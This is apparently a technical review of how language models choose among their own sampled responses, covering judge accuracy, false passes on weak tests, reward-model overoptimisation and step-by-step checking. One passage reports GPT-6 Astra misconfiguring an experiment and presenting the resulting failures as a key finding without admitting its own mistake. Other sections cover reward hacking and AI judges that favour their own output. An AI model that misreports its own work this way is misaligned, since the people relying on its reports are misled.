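LLaMA 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both chose among hundreds of their own draws, and both faced an immense number of possible texts. Gemini was a far better judge, though. With its usual prompt and 20 checks per solution, it accepted about 93% of correct solutions and 7% of wrong ones in a test on six older AIME problems. Acceptance by such a judge multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 13. For LLaMA 7B, the rough calculation earlier gives a factor of only 1.08. (Zhao and colleagues set the cut-off between accepting and rejecting to balance the two kinds of error on this same test, so 13 is probably a little flattering.)

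In a further experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged Pro's solutions, and the numbers solved were 7 on AIME, 456 on MATH, 119 on LiveBench Math and 84 on LiveBench Reasoning. Pro did better as a judge on all four, by 16 problems on LiveBench Math and 13 on LiveBench Reasoning. On MATH, judging with Flash was slightly worse than counting.

Some large commercial models also judged solutions poorly. Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of solutions, one correct and one incorrect, from cases left over from their experiments, and asked other models to pick the correct one. GPT-4o chose correctly 43% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length, scored 84.5%. The pairs were deliberately hard, and all these models are now at least two years old.

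The number of checks also mattered, as Problem 11 shows. If Gemini had checked each solution only once, the correct one would almost certainly have passed, but so would up to 75 wrong ones on average, based on the scores above and those of the less common answers. A random pick among the accepted solutions could then have given the correct answer, 601, as rarely as one time in 76. Taking the majority verdict of 50 checks would have worked better, but still poorly, because the answers 6 and 0 also passed more than half of their checks. Averaging the checks let Gemini find the right solution because it preserved the difference between 98% and 76%, whereas a majority verdict counts both as passes.

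Even where taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts gains little, averaging them can still rank solutions, provided that the judge accepts good ones more often than bad ones. LLaMA gave only two verdicts per response.

Gemini also compared solutions directly, which LLaMA never did. On MATH, self-selection without these comparisons solved 457 problems, three fewer than voting. With them, it solved 467. The leading solutions had average scores close to 90%, so the scores alone barely distinguished them. Zhao and colleagues explain that models often overlook an error when they read one solution but can recognise it once they know where to look. Where two solutions differ, at least one is probably wrong, so the model can look for the error there.

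### Responses with no answer to count

Some of this carries over to harmlessness, but the majority vote doesn't. Mirzaei notes that for prose, the realistic alternative to letting the model choose is to take one response arbitrarily. The model's choice may well be better than that, even if it would lose to a vote. In Mirzaei's own figures, however, the small models' choices were hardly better than a single response.

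Sorting responses into refusals and answers and returning one from the larger group would only exaggerate what the model already does. If the model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, the user would nearly always see a refusal. But a judge is most needed for prompts that usually get harmful answers, and if a prompt gets one 70% of the time, the user would nearly always see one.

Averaging many checks should carry over more easily because it doesn't require a single right answer. It would also have ranked LLaMA's sampled responses much more finely, but it probably wouldn't have helped the 7B models much because their verdicts were barely better than chance.

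Comparing responses directly is likely to work less well for detecting harm than for finding mathematical errors. If two solutions give different answers, at least one must be wrong, but a refusal and a careful, helpful reply may both be harmless despite being very different. Two responses can also contain the same dangerous advice, so that no disagreement between them signals the problem.

It's also unclear whether judging harm is easier than avoiding it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives three reasons why checking can be easier than writing. Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it, checking a solution can take less computation than finding it, and people can admire a great play without being able to write one. Harmlessness doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Whether instructions for mixing chemicals are dangerous is partly a matter of fact, but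 whether a joke is demeaning is closer to a matter of taste.

Davidson and colleagues tested only facts. They trained eight open models on invented ones, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that Qwen-2 models gained less than one point from judging their own answers to trivia questions. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, while Song and colleagues used the models' own mistakes. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it's much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". A model choosing among its own answers has to reject mistakes that were plausible enough for it to produce, which is harder than what most benchmarks for judges test.

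They also found that models trained to replace an old answer with a new one stopped giving the old answer but still judged both answers correct. If safety training has a similar effect, a model could stop writing a certain kind of harmful response but still approve of it when acting as a judge. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

### Current models and their own work

Models have become much better at mathematics since these experiments, and training a model to judge its own text can help a great deal, even if the model is small. But researchers have also found that models tend to rate their own work too highly. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* gives a simple reason to expect this. A judge often marks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two, and two runs of the same model are more likely to agree than runs of two different models, including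 when both are wrong.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a model's self-preference also depends on what it is told about its identity. When the researchers told one model that it was another, it favoured that other model. The bias appeared in evaluations of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. This suggests that some self-preference comes from labels rather than from the text. Hiding who wrote a response might therefore remove part of the bias, but it wouldn't remove errors that the writer and the judge share.

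The research group Epoch AI found related problems when it gave models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements the group sets for its employees. Both did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that involve judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, without identifying its own mistake. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer versions of both models and four others on the group's tasks, and none met its standard for employees.

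When a model chooses among its own responses, a general preference for its own work raises all the scores and needn't change which response wins. The preference does more damage when developers add responses from people or other models, because the model may then choose its own response over a better one. It also makes the model a poor judge of whether its best response is good enough to return, which is the decision that matters when all the responses are harmful.

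## When more draws make the chosen response worse

In most of the experiments so far, extra draws at worst wasted computation, but they can also make the chosen response worse. If the judge only accepts or rejects, it will eventually accept a response even on the hardest problems, where its approval is least reliable. If the judge gives fine-grained scores, a long search tends to select the responses it overrates most.

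### Code that passes incomplete tests

False acceptances are easy to count in programming, because researchers can rerun accepted code on a stricter test suite. Stroebl and colleagues did this with two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the tests that came with each task as the judge, and counted code as correct if it passed all the tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions of the benchmarks with many more tests. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

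One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the function passed. It failed the extended tests, which include decimals.

Code that passed the original tests was wrong more often when it came from weaker models than from stronger ones. For several weaker models, passing code was correct less often than a single unchecked draw from GPT-4o. These models can't match GPT-4o by drawing more, because their accuracy is limited by the share of their passing code that is correct. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

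A similar problem occurs in mathematics when the judge checks only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read through each step of solutions with correct answers. Every model produced some solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and neither more sampling nor tree search made these noticeably rarer.

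### The best number of draws when mistakes are costly

In these coding tests, drawing more responses does no harm if only correct solutions count. But a program with a hidden bug can be worse than no program, so Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct solution a value of 1, no solution a value of 0, and a false pass a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They did not penalise computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on the number of draws was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

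This is odd at first sight, since the hundredth draw for a problem is exactly as likely to be correct as the first. What changes is which problems are still waiting for a solution. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval:

- 58% of problems are easy, and a draw solves them 87% of the time.
- 42% are hard, and a draw solves them 13% of the time.
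- The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones.

The software stops at the first solution that passes. The last two columns give the chance, over all problems, that it stops at this draw with a correct or a wrong solution.

| Draw | Hard problems among those still open | Stops with a correct solution | Stops with a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
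| 3 | 97% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

From the third draw on, a passing solution is more likely to be wrong than right. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct solution does good, the software should stop after two draws. If it does twice as much harm, one draw is best, and if it does more than about five times as much, it is better not to use the model. Unlimited drawing would raise the share of correct solutions from 55.9% to 71.6%, but also the share of false passes from 11.0% to 28.4%.

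The low limits don't hold for every model. With extra draws, false passes became much more common for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually more common for the Code Llama and Command families. For those families, the best number of draws could be much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also have no evidence on how large the penalty is in practice, though it surely depends on what the code is for.

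### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

Iyengar reanalysed the same HumanEval and MBPP solutions in 2026 and measured the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests. On HumanEval, this rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by false acceptance rate. The order was the same on a third dataset, CodeContests.

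This is consistent with the finding that weaker models produce more false passes, because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose a weak model writes 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones, and 5% of the wrong ones pass. Then 45 of its 145 passing programs are wrong, or 31%. If a strong model writes 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones, and 30% of the wrong ones pass, only 30 of its 930 passing programs are wrong, or 3%. The strong model's wrong programs are six times as likely to pass, but it writes only a ninth as many.

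For judges that give scores, Iyengar found that setting a separate cut-off for each writer removes the effect. With one fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than from its 8B relative. When Iyengar set each writer's cut-off so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine of the 19 did so, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had given higher scores to both right and wrong answers from the larger model. A test suite has no cut-off to adjust, so its error rate has to be measured again whenever the writer changes.

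### How far selection moves the output

With a fine-grained score, the danger grows as selection gets stronger. Researchers usually measure the strength of selection with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares how likely each response is with and without selection. For every response that selection returns, one divides its probability with selection by its probability without it and takes the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats. If selection makes every response it returns exactly twice as likely as before, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

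The usual formula for best-of-N is

divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence between the distribution of chosen responses and that of single draws depends only on the number of draws, N, and not on whether the score is any good. A response that outscores a share u of all draws is chosen if the other N − 1 draws score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by N × u^(N − 1). The logarithm of this factor is log N + (N − 1) × log u. The average of log u over chosen responses is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 5.2 for 500 and 10 for 60,000.

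*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper limit. It is nearly exact when no two responses have the same score and the model is unlikely to write the same response twice.

A yes-or-no judge badly violates the first condition. Suppose it accepts half of all draws and the software picks at random among the accepted ones. With many draws, the software almost always returns an accepted response, and each accepted response is then twice as likely as it was in a single draw. The divergence therefore can't exceed 0.69 nats, even with a million draws, whereas a score without ties reaches that level with five.

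Li and colleagues' harmlessness score had only three levels. If half of LLaMA 7B's draws got the top level, choosing among 500 of them changed its output less than choosing among five would have with a fine-grained score. A change that small could do little of the kind of damage described next, and it may partly explain why choosing among 500 draws did neither good nor harm. The assistants that used a trained harmlessness judge did have a fine-grained score, but choosing among 16 draws changed their output by at most about 1.8 nats.

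### Scores that stop tracking quality

Even if a judge scores nearly every draw correctly, taking more draws can make its choice more likely to be harmful. Suppose that one draw in 400 is harmful but gets a higher score than anything else, and that the other 399 are harmless and scored correctly. A single draw is harmful 0.25% of the time. The judge's top choice is harmful 3.9% of the time with 16 draws and 71% of the time with 500.

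Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this with trained judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then had a small judge pick the best of up to 60,000 responses and checked how the large model scored the winner. With more draws, the score the small judge gave the winner kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

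Their results fit a simple formula. If d is the square root of the divergence, then

true quality gained = d × (α − βd)

where α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the judge's errors catch up. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For example, if the best number of draws were 16, the whole gain would be gone by about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

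Larger judges and more training data improved the outcome. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much the data help. The study trained newer small judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and took up to 8,192 draws. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, the divergence that a judge can safely support also grows only with the logarithm of that number, so developers who want to optimise a score much harder need vastly more comparisons.

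Random errors alone would not produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is true quality plus bell-shaped noise, selecting on it still raises true quality, only more slowly. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test of yes-or-no verdicts on school mathematics. A small model was right 20.9% of the time with one draw and 77.2% when a perfect judge chose from 32. When the researchers flipped 30% of the verdicts at random, accuracy with 32 draws fell to 28.7%. Flipping half of them left them uninformative, and accuracy fell to 21.1%, about the same as with one draw. Extra draws make the chosen response worse only if the errors favour bad responses among the top scores.

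Real reward models do make such errors. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model called OASST to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Quality was measured by whether the answers were correct, so the fall isn't an artefact of using one model to imitate people.

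### Limiting how much a score can do

The obvious remedy is to stop early, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows when that is enough. It compares best-of-N with an ideal way of choosing responses, using two numbers. The first, ε, is the judge's typical error on ordinary draws, measured as the square root of its average squared error. The second, C, is the largest factor by which the ideal method raises the probability of any response. If 1% of draws are good and the ideal method always returns one of those at random, C is 100.

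With scores between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-N against the ideal is, up to constant factors, at most

e^(−N/C) + ε√N

The first term is roughly the chance that the draws contain no good response, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. The second term grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it is in a single draw. If those are the responses the judge gets wrong, the average squared error can be up to N times as large, and the typical error up to √N times as large.

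The best N is around C × log(1/ε), and with that choice best-of-N does nearly as well as any method can guarantee. But choosing this N requires knowing C and ε, which can differ for every prompt. The guarantee also requires that the ideal method doesn't depend on extremely rare responses. If it does, C can be enormous even though the average factor is small, and the shortfall of best-of-N can be on the order of ε^(2/3) even with the best N. When ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large.

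Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from how far the method trusts the score. A setting called β controls the trust, with a higher β meaning more caution:

1. Take N draws and score them.
2. Find the cut-off at which the draws' scores exceed it by β on average, counting a draw below the cut-off as zero.
3. Go through a fresh set of draws one at a time. Accept each with a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at the cut-off to 1 at the highest possible score.
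4. Return the first accepted draw. If there is none, return one more ordinary draw.

With scores from 0 to 1 and a β of 0.1, this makes a response at most about 11 times as likely as before, whatever N is. The overrated harmful response in the earlier example would appear less than 3% of the time, compared with 71% when choosing the best of 500.

Once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant multiple of

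ε√C + βC + ε²/β

where C can now be the average factor rather than the largest one. N has disappeared from the formula, so further draws can't push the result below the guarantee, though quality may still slip if it started out above it. With β at ε/√C, all three terms equal ε√C, which matches the best that any method can guarantee, apart from a constant factor. Developers don't know ε or C in practice, so they still have to tune β.

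Huang and colleagues tested the method on several models with four reward models as judges. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, relative to a single draw, for a small Microsoft model called Phi-3-Mini:

| Judge | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

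The method prevented the damage the weakest judge caused but made almost no difference with the better judges. Many of the differences on this and the other tests were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers picked the best β for it but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 draws. They point out that when answers are simply right or wrong, their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

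Yu and colleagues consider this approach too conservative because it penalises every rare response, whether or not the judge is likely to misjudge it. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. Its predictions are poor for unusual responses, so they subtract the prediction error from the score. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% with 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the score and returning the most ordinary response worked even better.

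### Refusing instead of drawing again

Returning one harmful response can do far more damage than an unnecessary refusal. Discarding every response that the judge labels unsafe, as a precaution, still leaves the harmful ones that it wrongly labels safe.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on a simulated robot arm. At each step, a model proposed several short movements, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors predicted what each would do. The rule discarded every movement that looked unsafe and did nothing if none remained. On the same recorded decisions, it chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. Some of this increase may come from decisions where none of the first five candidates looked safe, so the rule would have done nothing if limited to those five.

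Across all 60 tasks, more candidates still helped slightly. With a score that weighed safety against progress, going from one candidate to 75 lowered the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect judge, the share fell to 4.5%.

A chatbot can also return a fixed refusal instead of a draw, and the coding results suggest when it should. Suppose that 95% of draws are harmless for nine prompts in ten, but only 5% are harmless for the tenth. The judge accepts 90% of harmless draws and 10% of harmful ones. If it accepts the first draw, that draw is harmless 98% of the time. If it rejects the first and accepts the second, the figure is 93%. It falls to 72% when the judge first accepts on the third draw and 45% on the fourth, because each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is one that mostly produces harmful draws.

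If a harmful response is ten times as bad as a harmless one is good, and a refusal counts as zero, a response is worth returning only if it is at least 91% likely to be harmless. In that case, the chatbot should draw at most two responses and refuse if the judge rejects both. It would give a harmful response to 2.3% of prompts, compared with 7.3% if it kept drawing until the judge accepted one, and would refuse only 2% of the ordinary prompts.

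This precaution fails when the number of draws is large. A judge that accepts 1% of harmful responses will accept at least one of 500 such responses 99.3% of the time. The chatbot would therefore almost never refuse, even if every response it could write to that prompt was harmful.

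## When the number of possible texts is the obstacle

Refusing is a poor remedy when a model can write a good response but 500 samples are unlikely to include one. Li and colleagues thought this was why LLaMA failed, because there are too many possible texts for random sampling to search. Their own results fit that explanation badly, but it is correct for some other tasks.

### Counting texts and adding up probability

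LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^450 different texts of 100 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in their machine translation study, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, that a vocabulary of that size allows more 20-token texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Whether sampling works depends on the total probability that the model gives to all acceptable texts, which is the p in the coverage formula, and not on these numbers. If that total is 20%, one draw in five is acceptable, whether ten texts share the 20% or 10^400 do. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

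Models also concentrate their probability on far fewer texts than the vocabulary allows. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point. It averaged 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct answering science questions, which gives about 50 billion effective possibilities for a text of 100 tokens. For a model without assistant training writing stories, it was 4.05, which gives about 10^61 for the same length. Sampling can succeed or fail in both cases, because the branching factor doesn't depend on which texts are acceptable.

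If a program can recognise acceptable responses, it's possible to bound their total probability without listing every text. *BEAVER* (2025) does this by growing a tree of unfinished texts, extending the most probable one each time. Suppose the acceptable responses it has completed add up to 61%, and the unfinished texts add up to 4%. The true total must then lie between 61% and 65%.

### When acceptable responses become rare

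The search-space argument is strongest for long responses in which every part has to be right. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being acceptable, whatever came before it, a 50-sentence response has a 0.9^50 chance of being acceptable, or about 0.5%.

| Sentences in the response | Acceptable responses | Draws for a 95% chance of one | Sentences written if a perfect judge checks each one |
|---|---|---|---|
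| 5 | 59% | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 35% | 7 | 11 |
| 20 | 12% | 24 | 22 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 580 | 56 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 113,000 | 111 |

Drawing 580 responses of 50 sentences each means generating 29,000 sentences. Checking each sentence as the model writes it, and rewriting only the ones that fail, takes about 56 sentences on average (50 divided by 0.9). Sampling whole responses takes far more because a single failed sentence means discarding the other 49, even if they are good.

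The LLaMA result seems to depend heavily on response length. When sampled once, LLaMA 7B gave a harmless response 64.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if its responses had been ten times as long and equally risky throughout, only about 1% would have been harmless.

The sentences in a real response aren't independent, though. A response that opens with a refusal usually goes on refusing. If each sentence were still acceptable 90% of the time, but the later ones were acceptable exactly when the first was, a 50-sentence response would also be acceptable 90% of the time.

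Coding agents show both effects. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous one. The agents completed 95% of the requests when they took them one at a time. At that rate, 20 independent requests would all succeed 36% of the time, and the agents got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking earlier work. They repaired some mistakes later, so 51% of chains ended with working code.

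Repeating whole chains helped much less than would be expected if attempts were independent. With eight attempts at each chain, at least one succeeded for 71% of chains. If every attempt had the same 51% chance of success, independent of the others, that figure would have been 99.7%. Some chains contained requests that nearly every attempt got wrong.

### Checking text before it is finished

A *prefix judge* scores unfinished text. Researchers usually call it a process verifier or a process reward model. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out how much such a judge can reduce the number of digits a generator has to produce in a very simple case. The generator writes strings of D binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and only the string of D zeros is acceptable.

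- **Whole strings.** A random string has D zeros with probability 1/2^D, so it takes 2^D strings on average to get the right one. Each string takes D calls to the generator, for a total of D × 2^D.
- **One digit at a time.** A perfect prefix judge rejects every 1 as soon as it appears, and the generator tries that position again. It takes two tries on average to get a 0, so the whole string takes 2D calls.

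For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40. Each additional digit more than doubles the larger number and adds two to the smaller.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used step-by-step checking on a real task of this kind. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, with 20 disks. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and it made no mistakes. At each move, the system asked a model repeatedly until one answer had k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree with one another, the chance of choosing the right move is

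1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes gives the whole task a 99% chance of success. Without voting, a single run would succeed with probability 10^−4577, so no feasible number of complete runs would help.

Voting worked because the right move was the most common answer. Prose has no such answers to count, so it still needs a judge.

### What a prefix judge has to know

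The perfect prefix judge in the binary example makes the generator almost unnecessary, because one could try each possible digit in turn and keep the one the judge accepts. For other tasks, building such a judge is as hard as doing the task. Botta and colleagues give the example of choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. Anyone can check a finished selection by adding it up, but deciding whether a partial selection can still reach the total is as hard as the original problem.

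They also prove that some tasks are hard for every method that can learn about the generator only by calling it. In their construction, the generator writes D − 1 random binary digits, then adds a last digit that makes the number of ones even if the first digits match a secret string, and odd otherwise. The task is to find a string with an even number of ones that this generator can write. A wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong, so any method needs on the order of 2^(D−1) calls, or about half a million when D is 20.

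A prefix judge of the kind they define wouldn't help here. It accepts an unfinished string if the string can be completed so that the total number of ones is even, which is always possible, so it accepts every unfinished string. A useful judge would also have to predict what this generator will write.

Harmlessness has the same difficulty. Almost any opening can lead to a harmless response, since even "First, fill the bottle with" could be followed by a retraction. A judge that checked only whether a harmless ending exists would therefore accept almost every opening. A more useful judge would estimate how likely the model is to finish the text harmlessly, which depends on the model as well as the text.

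### Erasing recent tokens

A prefix judge may detect a mistake only after the model has written several more tokens. In Botta and colleagues' method, the software therefore erases the last few tokens when the judge rejects the text, replaces them with the model's most probable tokens, and then returns to random sampling. It can do this only a fixed number of times.

They first tried this on strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. They trained a small model on such strings and collected unfinished strings that had led it into errors. Continuing from these, the model was right 33% of the time. Erasing the last token before continuing raised this to 37%, and erasing the last eight raised it to 79%. The model often failed because it coped badly with unusual text before the last token, rather than because of the last token itself.

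A simple judge trained on about 800 examples recognised errors with 93% accuracy. On 10,000 new prompts, using the judge to erase up to four times cut the number of errors from 462 to 200. Sampling only from the model's more probable tokens already prevents many errors, and with that restriction, erasing cut the number from 240 to 179.

The second experiment used CodeLlama 7B, a descendant of LLaMA-2 7B for programming. The model had to write test cases for a simple Python function, and the score was the share of requested tests that were correct and different from one another. The best ordinary sampling scored 66.0%, and erasing with a trained judge scored 71.4%, a gain of only a little over one standard error. Erasing with a program that recognised every error scored 71.9%, so a better judge could have added little in this setting. With much more random sampling, erasing with the trained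 judge raised the score from 26.9% to 44.0%, too large a difference to be chance.

The judge in this experiment, a single layer that took CodeLlama's internal activity as input, recognised errors with 96% accuracy. LLaMA-2 7B's written verdicts about harm were right 52% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a model's internal activity may contain information that its written verdicts don't.

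Going back can also make answers worse. In their study of branching factors, Yang and colleagues restarted a model's answers to exam questions from the 25th or the 200th token, and accuracy dropped substantially. They restarted every answer from the same points, whether or not it contained a mistake. Botta and colleagues, who went back only when a judge found a mistake, still got better results by erasing only when the judge was very confident of one.

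### When the judge makes mistakes

Going back over a step doesn't make the judge more accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that tries each of N steps up to R times and keeps the first result the judge accepts. If the judge rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of accepted results are wrong, the chance that every step is right is at least

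[(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N

More attempts make ρ^R smaller but don't change α. Each step therefore has a precision ceiling, and the ceilings multiply across steps. For a 95% guarantee over 50 steps, α must be below about 0.1%.

The next table applies this to the 50-sentence response. It assumes that the judge is equally accurate on good and bad text, that its errors are independent, and that attempts are unlimited.

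| Accuracy of the judge | Acceptable if it gives one verdict on each finished response | Acceptable if it checks every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 81% | 2.2% | 27.6% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 54.1% |
| 99% | 33.9% | 94.5% |

A judge as accurate as LLaMA 30B (81%) is nearly useless when it gives one verdict at the end but quite useful when it checks every sentence. A judge as accurate as LLaMA 7B (52%) is nearly useless either way.

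Most of this improvement in quality comes from the number of verdicts, and the judge could make just as many on finished responses. The 90% judge could check each finished response sentence by sentence and accept it only if all 50 sentences passed. The accepted responses would again be acceptable 54.1% of the time. But only about one response in 20,000 would pass, so the model would have to write about a million sentences to get one, compared with 61 when the judge checks during writing. Searching inside the response therefore saves computation, and for long texts it saves so much that checking only finished responses is impractical.

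In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) argue that accepting a bad step is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because the model builds on the bad step but can try again after a rejection. In the 50-sentence example, a judge that accepts 99% of good sentences and 10% of bad ones leads to an acceptable response 57% of the time. A stricter judge that accepts 90% of good sentences and 1% of bad ones raises this to 94%, and needs only about six more sentences.

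Current agents are often bad at this kind of checking. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. An outside check worked better. Telling the agent after each failed request that verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair its work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

### Going back at random

A prefix judge can also give a probability instead of a verdict. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define the value of an unfinished text as the chance that the model will finish it acceptably if it carries on as usual. If a judge knew these values exactly, software could choose each next token with a probability proportional to

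(the model's probability for the token) × (the value of the text with that token added)

The responses would then have the same distribution as complete samples with all the unacceptable ones removed, and the model would need to write only one response.

Small errors in the values can add up over a long text. In one of the paper's examples, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it has no *c*. Suppose the judge overrates every text ending in *a* by 10% but is otherwise exactly right. The software then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in 20 letters, but 2,000 letters would contain about 48 extra *a*'s, which chance would rarely produce. The texts still never contain a *c*, so this error distorts the mix of responses without letting unacceptable ones through.

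In another example, the judge reacts one token late. It's no help in choosing the next token, but it can tell whether the previous choice was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, uses this by sometimes going backwards:

1. With probability one half, leave the text as it is.
2. Otherwise, either add a token or erase the last one.
3. Give each possible new token the weight in the formula above, and give erasing a weight equal to the judge's score for the current text.

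If the judge overrates an unfinished text, the software is more likely to write that text but also more likely to erase its last token, and the two effects cancel out in the long run. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the finished responses get as close as desired to the correct distribution if the scores for unfinished texts are never off by more than some fixed factor and the scores for finished responses are exact. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the length, or with its cube when counting runs that stop on an unfinished text and have to start again. A known refinement reduces the cube to a square. Drawing whole responses can take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with length.

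VGB is guaranteed to reach the correct distribution only if it has an exact final judge, which is a serious limitation for harmlessness. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that without such a judge, most good responses still keep a reasonable share of their proper probability, but only after a number of steps that grows with the fifth power of the length, and something would still have to choose among the results.

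In one of their experiments, a small model had to write sentences without the letter "e". The usual method blocks every token that contains an "e", which guarantees that the rule is followed but can force the model into an awkward phrase when the natural next word is forbidden. VGB could go back and start the phrase differently, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to models that generate continuous data instead of tokens. When the prefix judge made larger errors, the method needed more steps, but the results were about as accurate.

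*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies a judge that estimates how many more steps a text needs. If the judge's errors are random and independent, the software can average repeated estimates, and going back to an earlier point in the text remains efficient. If the errors are small but follow the worst possible pattern, no efficient method exists. A language model that judges the same text repeatedly tends to repeat its mistakes, so averaging may not remove them.

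### When a perfect search makes the text worse

Better search can lead to worse text if the search target is wrong. Stahlberg and Byrne showed this with a model that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. Translation software normally searches for the text the model rates most probable, usually with beam search, which extends several unfinished translations at once and keeps only the most probable few, such as the top ten. This can miss the most probable complete translation, and nobody knew how often it did.

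Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to search exactly for the most probable translation. Every added token lowers the probability of a text, so once an unfinished translation is less probable than some finished one, the software can discard it and all its continuations. This rules out enough texts to make an exact search feasible, though still too slow for practical use.

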